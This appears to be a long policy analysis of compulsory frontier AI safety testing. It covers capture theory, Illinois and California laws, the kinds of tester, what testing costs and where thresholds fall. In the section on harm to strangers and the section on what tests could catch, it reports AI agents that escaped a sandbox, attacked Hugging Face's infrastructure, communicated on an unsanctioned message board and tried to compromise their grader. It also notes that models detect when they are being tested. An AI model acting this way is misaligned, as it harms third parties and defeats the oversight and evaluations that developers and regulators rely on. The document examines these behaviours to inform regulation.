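Anti-monopoly critics want public authorities to set the terms. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said that existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books." Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies needed no exemption for legitimate safety work. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed a temporary structure for safety talks until Washington had better leadership. Gomez is closer to these critics than to the R Street Institute,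 since he wants government to lead and companies to advise.

The free-market camp would shrink a public safety institute or hand its work to private firms, while the anti-monopoly camp has reason to strengthen it, as long as companies don't control its tests. Fatima Faisal Khan thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors, because there are only about five frontier developers to assess. But the government would need to recruit the same scarce experts, who can earn more at an AI lab.

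### Wanting, benefiting and justifying

People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture often treat three claims as one: that incumbents want a rule, that the rule benefits them, and that the rule is unjustified. OpenAI and Anthropic's published proposals show that they want some rules, but the other two claims need separate evidence.

A company may want a rule that leaves it worse off. It may be trying to head off something more expensive, which the R Street Institute gives as one of the industry's motives. It may also fail to foresee how technology will change, and Yandle noted that such changes can make the rules that protected a company hold it back. A developer that lobbied for mandatory tests of very large models might regret it if smaller models caught up and were exempt from the tests.

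A rule that helps one AI company may also help its rivals. OpenAI wants one federal law to replace state laws covering the same frontier risks. That could save OpenAI money, but it could also help a start-up that can't afford to follow several sets of state rules.

Even a rule that does protect incumbents may be worth having. Drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective, and large firms can absorb the cost far better than small ones. According to Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman cites this requirement as one that may improve safety on balance and still weaken competition. He says the same of the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which aimed to make American banks safer and led many small banks to leave the market.

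A testing rule that benefits incumbents may still be worth keeping. Suppose a rule drives two small AI developers out of business. With less competition, the remaining companies raise their prices, and customers pay $40 million a year more. The rule is probably worth keeping if it also prevents $200 million of expected damage each year, but probably not if it prevents only $10 million. The incumbents collect the same extra $40 million in both cases and would lobby equally hard for it, so their lobbying doesn't show how much damage the rule prevents. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) similarly warns against concluding that the regulatory cure is always worse than the disease.

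Capture theory is more useful for choosing between versions of a rule. Stigler asked why the US government limited oil imports with quotas if its purpose was national defence. A tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the Treasury would have collected the money that went to refineries under the quotas. This made him suspect that defence wasn't the real reason.

The same comparison applies to safety testing. If the purpose is to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, government experts could test every model above a threshold at public expense. A law that instead made each developer hire approved auditors would favour companies with more money. It might still be the better choice if the government couldn't recruit enough testers, but its supporters would have to show that the government couldn't.

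### The laboratories' reply, and how to test it

The laboratories reply that safety rules can apply to the most dangerous systems without burdening small firms. OpenAI's June proposal calls for a federal framework that reduces risk "without locking today's industry structure into law." The framework would require a government evaluation only for the most capable models, and the evaluators could not block a release. If they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under those terms, the evaluation would do little to keep new firms out of the market, and possibly little to prevent a catastrophe.

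Fatima Faisal Khan points out that OpenAI says its plan would protect start-ups but includes nothing to ensure it. Nobody can tell whether the plan would protect them until OpenAI specifies the threshold and who pays. But parts of the proposal are hard to explain as simple self-interest. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, which would cost a large developer money. OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, says the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and give companies no blanket protection. OpenAI also wants developers to report serious incidents, but Khan notes that a developer can't observe incidents once its model's weights are public. In practice, the duty would fall mainly on developers of closed models, including OpenAI.

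Anthropic has asked for a stricter regime. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could then block the release, or even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Most companies would be reluctant to give the government such power over them. But the government would also have this power over Anthropic's rivals, much like the aviation board's power over new airlines. The request is therefore consistent with both sincere concern and self-interest.

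Other evidence is slightly more informative. Amodei has argued for testing and auditing since at least 2023, when he proposed them to a Senate committee, according to The American Conservative. That was before Anthropic had most of its present market position to protect, although he may already have expected to gain from them. However, Amodei's essay asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, while Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. If Anthropic asked for more in private than in public, that would be a reason to distrust its stated purpose. But the companies may have wanted different things. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks, and that he saw no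 need for a waiver.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its proposals are. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). In a close race, a delay that long could be a serious disadvantage. However, the figure is Anthropic's own, and better security also protects a valuable product from theft. The delay would be stronger evidence if an outside evaluator confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to start and that a competitor had gained ground in the meantime.

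The best way to test companies' motives would be to offer them a version of their own rule without the competitive advantage. For example, a legislature could keep the tests and the power to block a release, but have the government pay for new entrants' testing, bar developers' employees from setting the pass marks, and make the companies liable for severe harm. A company worried about catastrophe should still want the bill passed, even if it disliked the terms, while one that mainly wanted protection from rivals would have little reason to keep supporting it.

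## The case for safety testing required by law

A rule that suits AI companies may still be justified, so the case for compulsory testing has to be judged on its four premises. First, a developer doesn't bear all the harm from a disaster that its model causes. Second, outsiders can't judge a model without access to it. Third, a tester who can lose that access at any moment is in a weak position. Fourth, requiring every large developer to test keeps the careful ones from being put at a disadvantage.

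### Harm to strangers and hidden information

A developer that releases a model early collects the extra sales, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. Liability can shift only part of this cost, which economists call an externality, back to the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A large developer could perhaps pay for property damage on that scale, but it couldn't compensate the people who died.

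An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was a milder case of the same problem. During a set of tests called ExploitGym, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped the sandbox, the sealed-off system meant to contain them. Hundreds of the agents then attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hugging Face hosts AI models and had no say in how OpenAI built its sandbox.

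The incident also hurt OpenAI, which paused some of its training, slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. Developers therefore have some reason to prevent such incidents even without a law, but OpenAI had the same reason before July and still did not prevent this one.

The second premise is that outsiders can't tell how carefully a developer has tested its models. Suppose two developers both announce that their models can't help anyone carry out a serious cyber-attack, but one spent three months checking and the other spent an afternoon. The two announcements look the same to a customer or a minister, so the careful developer gets little reward for the extra work.

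Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only internally. About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran an internal research model. Customers couldn't have tried it, and an institute that tests models shortly before their public release might not have seen it until after the attack. Beth Barnes of METR said in the interview *The most important graph in AI right now* that she wanted to dispel the idea that "the experts must be on top of this". Her interviewers added that, without regulation, policymakers can't get the information they need to decide whether to act.

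A cheaper remedy would be to make developers publish their own test results, as Illinois does. Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer that ran a weak test and honestly reported a reassuring result might break no rule. Large developers must also send a state agency summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The agency would need its own experts and access to the model to judge whether the assessments were any good.

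### Borrowed access and the careful developer

Private testers, like public institutes, may hesitate to criticise a developer whose permission they need. METR's investigation of the July incident used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The analysis relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the California state senator Jerry McNerney. If OpenAI had refused to provide free access, METR would have had to raise the money elsewhere or investigate less, though this doesn't mean that its findings were wrong.

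A legal right of access would stop developers from refusing tests, but it wouldn't make them helpful. A company that resented a test could send the version with all its safeguards on, answer questions slowly and assign its best engineers to other work. The law would have to specify which versions and records testers may demand. Even then, testers would probably learn more from companies that wanted to cooperate, so a sensible institute would keep its voluntary agreements and use the legal power when they failed.

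The fourth premise is that competition can discourage a developer from testing unless its rivals must test too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month of thorough testing costs a developer $10 million, and that a developer that delays its launch by a month loses $200 million in sales to a rival that doesn't. If only one of them tests, it loses $210 million. If both must test, neither gains a month on the other, and each loses about $10 million. A company could therefore refuse to test alone and still sincerely want a law that required everyone to test.

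In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) notes that the company explicitly cited competitive pressure. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. A pause by a company that is behind may not make the world safer, because the leader would carry on.

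A common duty works only if it covers the rivals that matter. SB 315 applies its audit requirement to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027 these companies must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate such a model in Illinois. A Chinese company above both thresholds would have to file one if it offered its model there, but a rival with $400 million in revenue wouldn't, however capable its model was. That exemption protects small firms but weakens the fourth premise.

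OpenAI seems willing to accept a common duty. Illinois, California and New York have nearly identical definitions and reporting rules for frontier AI, and OpenAI has endorsed this shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only Illinois, however, requires audits.

The first two of these premises justify requiring developers to submit to tests, and the third justifies a right of access that developers can't revoke. None of them shows that a tester should also decide whether a model goes on sale. A legislature would need some confidence that the tests can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one before granting that power.

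### What a test could have caught

The July incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its agents. But it also complicates the case for compulsory testing, because the agents escaped during a test. A law that only required more tests of the same kind would have created more chances to escape.

Outsiders could have helped most by checking how the test was set up and run, rather than by examining the model. A specialist who inspected the sandbox beforehand might have found the way out before the agents did. An outside observer inside the company could have noticed the more than 70,000 messages that the agents exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. Any public institute that runs such tests itself needs the same precautions, and a mandate that requires dangerous tests should also require an independent check of the test environment.

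The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them. If they had succeeded unnoticed, OpenAI would have had a worthless score that looked real. Testers therefore need the full record of what the agents did as well as the results.

The audit that SB 315 requires from 2028 might have caught part of the problem. An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, which must cover risks from internal use and from models that get around oversight. A good auditor could have found out if OpenAI had built a worse sandbox than it promised. But OpenAI could still have passed the audit by meeting a promised standard that was too weak.

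Illinois law might not have required a report of the incident either. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not arise in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Lawyers could disagree about whether 1,200 agents breaking out of a hacking test meets that description. Legislatures that want to learn from near misses should include them in the definition of a critical safety incident.

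### Four kinds of tester

A law that requires testing must also specify who does it. The main candidates, which differ most in whom they depend on, are a public institute, an independent verifier (a private organisation that the state licenses or recognises to audit AI developers), an evaluator embedded in the AI company, and a freestanding body with its own endowment.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who can end the arrangement | Who sees the result |
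|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | The government, and the developer too if access is voluntary | The government and the developer; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else the next year | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted report |
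| Verifier or auditor under California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Normally the company under assessment | That company | That company; the state can also strike off the verifier or auditor | That company, and others if it agrees |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | The company | The company | The company, and others as the contract allows |
| Endowed institute | Donors, who can't take the money back | Its own board | Its own board | Anyone, through its publications |

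The best argument for a public institute is that it can put every developer's model through the same test without needing any of them as a client. It can also use classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon would work, a tester may need information that a government would not give to a private auditor. If the advice would work, the institute can warn the officials who would have to respond.

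Governments can also change their minds. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, calls public bodies of this kind "politically fragile" and writes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its institute in less than two years. The office still tests models under a new name, so "dismantled" is too strong, but he is right that a minister can redirect such a body quickly. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, proposed making testers somewhat more independent of officials by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments that security agencies make under President Trump's June order. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Liu concedes that the extra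 step would take time and resources.

Private verifiers can pay salaries that a civil service can't, and a state can require audits without first building a laboratory. SB 315 is the first US law to require audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Every year, the developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise and show it whatever it reasonably needs. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it can redact trade secrets and security details. A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license verifiers (DLA Piper, 2026), and Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

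Under the final text of SB 813, California will recognise verifiers, but no developer has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In a press release, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

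An early draft of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. If someone injured by a certified model sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators later dropped this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change removed a reason for developers to hire a verifier and a reason to look for the most lenient one.

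The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered ones from auditing compliance with state law. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to audited financial statements. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill was premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. Her objection is a good one and also applies to Illinois. Accountants check a company's figures against shared rules, whereas two AI auditors might disagree about what counts as adequate when assessing the same safeguards. A public institute could help by writing and testing the standards, even if private firms did the audits.

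An embedded evaluator could see more than either. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access to a company's systems, training and safety practices, much like an employee's. They would check that staff followed safety procedures, report incidents as they happened and give their own view of each model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined Amodei's call the same day. An embedded evaluator would have had the best chance of any tester of catching the July escape while it was under way.

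Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. But the law requires those supervisors and banks can't remove them, whereas Anthropic would be admitting its evaluators voluntarily, and it has already rewritten one safety commitment under competitive pressure. The comparison would hold if a law guaranteed the evaluators' access and let them report to a public body without the company's consent.

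Wallsten's own proposed institute would be the most independent of the four and the least like a testing body. It would have about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year, paid from an endowment that its donors couldn't take back. As a precedent, he cites the irrevocable $280 million trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. A fund of that size would cover the institute's budget if it paid out about 4.3% a year.

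The institute would study how AI companies compete, whether safety frameworks change what they do, and what went wrong in incidents. It would not test models or need access to them. Wallsten thinks that existing safety institutes test models partly "because testing is measurable", and that questions about incentives may matter more. His argument fits the July incident, where a good account of why OpenAI trusted its sandbox might be more useful than another test score. But a scholar outside the company would struggle to write that account, and could not learn whether a framework ever stopped a release without reading the company's emails.

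A legislature could fund a tester with the same kind of endowment and give it a right of access. Neither a minister nor a developer could then cut off its funding, though testing costs more than scholarship. The computing credits for METR's single inquiry would have used about a thirtieth of Wallsten's annual budget.

### When the audited company pays

Before 2008, banks chose and paid their credit-rating agencies. A bank could leave a strict agency for a lenient one, so an agency's managers had a reason to give banks the benefit of the doubt even without a bribe.

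SB 315 addresses the most obvious form of this conflict by barring developers from making the auditor's fee depend on the result, and by barring either party from having a financial interest in the other. SB 813 has a similar rule on fees. But a fixed fee for this year's audit doesn't protect next year's contract, so an auditor may have reason to soften a critical report even if the developer never threatens to leave. For example, if an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for nine more years, a critical report that adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing the client immediately would cost it $2.25 million in expected profit.

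Individual auditors may face the same temptation. AB 1405 bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they take part in the audit, but they could sign a favourable report and apply for a job there soon afterwards. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

Public bodies can depend on industry money too. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, cites an estimate that fees from applicant companies fund 65% of the work of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA negotiates with the industry over how to use those fees and reports back on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now thinks this weakens the agency. Staff also move between the agency and the industry. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months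 of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner.

A drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its medicine to a more lenient American regulator. Letting developers choose their auditor probably does more harm than making them pay for one. Illinois could therefore keep charging developers but choose the auditors itself. The state would collect a levy, assign each developer an auditor from an approved list for a fixed term of perhaps three years, and receive the full report at the same time as the developer. The auditor would have little to gain from pleasing the developer, but it might try to please the state, which is a reason to publish as much of the report as security allows.

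### Public testing alongside private evaluators

If every large developer hires its own evaluators, a taxpayer could reasonably ask why the government should test the same models again. Companies that signed the September accord with President Trump have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Evaluators who work inside a company all year will know more about it than an institute that has access to a model for two weeks. Having the institute repeat their automated tests would be a poor use of scarce experts.

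But someone has to check the evaluators, and their clients are badly placed to do it. A public institute could retest one in five of the models that private evaluators pass, chosen at random. If the retests reliably found serious faults, an evaluator that had passed five faulty models would have about a 67% chance of being caught at least once. The institute would need far fewer staff than if it tested every model, and evaluators wouldn't know in advance which of their reports it would check.

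Private evaluators also work for one client at a time, under confidentiality terms that each client negotiates. An evaluator might find that a client's model can disable a common type of security software but have no right to tell anyone else. A public institute that had seen the same ability in three companies' models could warn the software's maker without naming the companies. The institute would need the evaluators' findings to do this, so a law that recognises private evaluators should require them to share serious findings with the institute.

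Finally, a company that hires evaluators voluntarily can stop. A developer that is short of money, or that has just trained a model it has reason to worry about, might be the first to let the contract lapse. Public testers would then be examining the company for the first time, unless they had kept up their own access and skills.

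## What safety testing costs and who bears it

There seems to be no official estimate of what the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois will cost the companies they cover. The published figures come from researchers, a government department and lobby groups, and each covers only part of what private audits and public testing cost.

### The parts of the bill

Staff time is the part that governments usually estimate. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. It expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on these reports, or about 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a Californian study of privacy rules, each company would spend about $33,500. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups replied that 5,000 hours was much too low, though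 they had an interest in a high number. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, collected these figures and also asked three chatbots for estimates. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, and such varied estimates are weak evidence.

Filling in a quarterly report is much less work than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, estimates that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor would spend a few weeks or months testing one system and take most of what the company said on trust. An audit that reproduced some of the company's own tests and interviewed its staff would cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight would cost several million a year. The proposal attaches "very high uncertainty" to all these numbers. Large developers could easily afford such audits. According to *Domestic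 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Dario Amodei expected in 2024 that a frontier model would cost about $1 billion to train. A $1 million audit would add 0.1% to that.

Computing used to be a trivial part of testing costs, but it no longer is for AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine sets of tasks once. A single run isn't enough, because an agent that gets 60% of tasks right on one attempt may get only 25% right eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. In November 2026, *AutoformBench* (2026) reported a bill of $125,606 for testing nine models on a set of advanced mathematics problems. More than half went on problems that at most one model could solve.

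Neither of these was a safety test, but safety testers also need to find the limit of what a model can do, so they too will spend heavily on tasks that most models fail. They may also have to buy the tasks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a client wanted a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testers could then use the set on every developer's models until the flaws became public.

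The cost of computing also depends heavily on the model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1, at April 2025 prices. A small developer whose model is cheap to run would therefore pay much less for computing than a large developer with an expensive model.

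Giving outsiders secure access is harder to price. A company can lend auditors monitored laptops, have them work in its offices, or use software that lets them question a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the British institute have tried this kind of software, but only on small systems that Anthropic wasn't selling. If access isn't secure, a leak could cost a developer far more than the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier companies, and that an auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas between them. Leaks could be a bigger worry for a start-up whose whole value lies in one new technique.

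Developers have largely avoided losing sales to delayed releases by giving testers less time, which leaves the public with weaker tests. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and that they share one connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit.

Finally, legal uncertainty burdens companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. A cautious company might respond by promising less in its framework. The federal government may be adding to the uncertainty. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants legislation, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".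 If that's right, developers face the burdens of a strict regime without knowing how to comply with it.

### One bill, two companies

The same test can burden two companies very differently. Suppose a test costs $2 million, of which $1.5 million pays the testers and $500,000 pays the company's own staff to help them. One company has annual revenue of $20 billion and the other $20 million.

| Rule | Cost to the $20 billion company | Cost to the $20 million company |
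|---|---|---|
| Every developer pays for its own test | 0.01% of revenue | 10% of revenue |
| Only developers with revenue above $500 million must take the test | 0.01% | Nothing |
| Every developer takes the test and the state pays the testers | 0.0025% | 2.5% |
| Every developer waits 30 days and pays no fee | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The $500 million revenue threshold removes the small company's burden. A company that grew just past the threshold would owe $2 million, but that would be only 0.4% of its revenue, so it would have little reason to stay below it.

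If the state pays the testers, the small company still has to spare its own engineers, which costs it 2.5% of revenue. Ten tests would cost taxpayers $15 million, more than the American institute's 2024 budget. Alternatively, the government could cover the full $4 million for two tests by charging both companies the same percentage of revenue. The large company would pay about $3,996,000 and the small one about $4,000. That would be fair to the small company, but the testers would get nearly all their money from one company that they test.

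The last row assumes that a new model would raise each company's revenue by a fifth, and that a month's delay permanently loses that month's extra sales. The voluntary American scheme's 30-day access period would cause such a delay if a developer held back its launch for it. The large company would lose about $329 million and the small one about $329,000, so the large company would much rather pay a $2 million fee than wait a month, while the small one would rather wait. A legislature that worries about small developers should therefore offer them a free test, even a slow one, and charge large developers for a fast one.

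A start-up with nothing else to sell is an exception, because it has no income while it waits. If it spends $20 million a year, a 30-day wait costs it about $1.6 million in wages and rent.

### Lessons from a data protection law

The arithmetic above supports the R Street Institute's view that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, at least when the fee is fixed, but it can't show whether such costs change a market. The best evidence on that question comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that the European Union began to enforce in May 2018.

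*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the law seems to have prevented successes as well as failures. Using a model of supply and demand, the economists estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would eventually fall by 32%, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

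In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect.

The GDPR protects EU residents wherever a developer is based, so the economists had no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Something else that happened in 2018 could explain part of the change, but the survey answers make it hard to believe the law had no effect.

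Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, looked more directly at whether large firms gained. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which outside companies supplied each site with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement began, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15%, and concentration among them had risen by 17%. Google and Facebook gained the most. The journal version gives the same two figures.

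Both changes had disappeared from the market as a whole by the end of 2018, but they lasted longer in advertising, where regulators had been most critical. Concentration in advertising rose by 25.3% in the first week and was still 6.3% above its old level at the end of the year. The economists trusted the first week's results more than the later ones, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and would probably have kept doing so without the law. EU regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so stricter enforcement might have had a longer-lasting effect.

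Neither study is much help in predicting what would happen if a government tested the models of a few large developers. The GDPR applies to any firm that handles EU residents' personal data, and even to a hobbyist with a free app, while the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover 15 companies at most. The GDPR also reduced what firms could earn, because it limited how they could use personal data. In the German survey, 38% of developers that relied on advertising reported lower advertising revenue for this reason. A safety test adds to a developer's costs but usually leaves it free to sell the same product.

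One finding is still useful: nobody could tell in advance which apps would succeed, and the same may be true of AI developers. The R Street Institute cites research that found five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, with another ten close behind. A costly test that discouraged one of those ten could have a large effect on the market, even if it affected no other small firm.

Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose because of customers' choices. Websites that wanted fewer suppliers tended to keep the biggest ones, perhaps because those seemed legally safer. So a rule can help large firms even if small ones can afford to comply with it.

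### Where to draw the line

A threshold can spare small developers these costs, but lawmakers have to choose what to base it on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls for a compromise between what they want to regulate, which here is danger, and what they can measure.

| Threshold | Whom it catches | How a developer can avoid it | A small firm with a dangerous model | A model with open weights |
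|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Developers with the largest training runs | Build on an existing model, or use more computing after training | Exempt if its training run is below the threshold | Covers the original developer but may miss people who modify the model |
| Revenue | Companies with large sales | Live on investors' money, or move the work to a separate company | Exempt | Exempt if the developer gives the model away and earns little from other products |
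| Capability | Anyone whose model can do certain dangerous things | Test the model badly, or make it look weaker than it is | Covered, once somebody tests the model | Covered, but a finding after release comes too late |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use and therefore whether the rules will apply. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that the models with the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold automatically exempts small developers.

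But computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a frontier model while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and giving the finished model more computing power when people use it. A developer might match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by training one with only 10²⁴ and letting it make many attempts at each question. None of the laws the paper reviews attaches duties to computing power used after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes, however, that many methods of using this extra computing power stop improving results after a certain point, so an old model given 100,000 times more probably couldn't use most of it.

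Lawmakers have closed some of the other gaps. California counts the computing used for later fine-tuning. An October 2025 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum found that New York's RAISE Act, which legislators later amended, also covered small models that a developer had derived from large ones. The AI Now Institute's more basic objection is that a model's danger depends on how people use it. That's a good reason to regulate uses as well, but it doesn't help an institute decide which upcoming models to test first.

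A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as computing gets cheaper. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* identified no model above 10²⁶ operations. If a start-up can one day afford such a training run, a rule meant for large companies will apply to it too. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

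Revenue is a good measure of who can pay for a test, but it doesn't reliably identify whose model needs one. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model without having any sales. SB 53 deals with this by basing its duties on both the model and the developer's revenue. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases one, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, but only those with revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties. The Illinois audit duty has a similar two-part threshold. The New York text that the Future of Privacy Forum examined instead covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing, which would include the laboratory with no sales.

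Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law regulate large developers as companies, whichever models they build. A company would then gain nothing by keeping a model just below a computing threshold. However, this approach wouldn't cover a small firm that built something dangerous.

Only a capability threshold is based on the danger itself. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian bill in 2024, he asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of its cost and computing power. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs further testing, and a careless test may miss the danger. Even a careful test may give too low a score, because models have begun to detect when they are being tested, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios.

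The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the US centre write a capability-based definition, consult the private sector on it, and update it as models improve. Technical experts would then be in charge of the definition, but large developers would have a say in which of their rivals it covered.

The EU combines measures differently. Its computing threshold applies automatically, and officials can add a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it (Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*). I think this is the better design, because the automatic rule gives most companies certainty and officials can still cover a model that nobody expected. The law could then use revenue only to decide who pays.

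### Small firms and open weights

Suppose a company with ten employees and $1 million in revenue downloads an open model and spends $300,000 training it further on virology. The resulting model gives advice on making a pathogen that is good enough to be dangerous. A revenue threshold would exempt the company, and a computing threshold might too, depending on whether the law counted the original developer's computing. Only a rule based on the model's capabilities would clearly cover the company, and somebody would have to notice the model before the rule could be applied.

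An institute could look for such models cheaply. At the April 2025 price for DeepSeek-R1, running a hundred sets of tasks like Cybench would cost less than $200 in computing, though staff would cost far more. The institute could screen many small models this way, then use public money to fully test the few with worrying results. The ten-person company would still have to answer questions and perhaps delay its launch. But a firm's small size seems a weak reason to exempt it if its model could help someone start an epidemic.

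The institute would first have to know that the model existed. Companies that rent out computing power could help it detect large training runs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's vetoed bill would have placed duties on these companies, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers. But a $300,000 project would be hard to pick out among thousands of harmless ones, so a reporting threshold low enough to catch it would burden many firms for little benefit.

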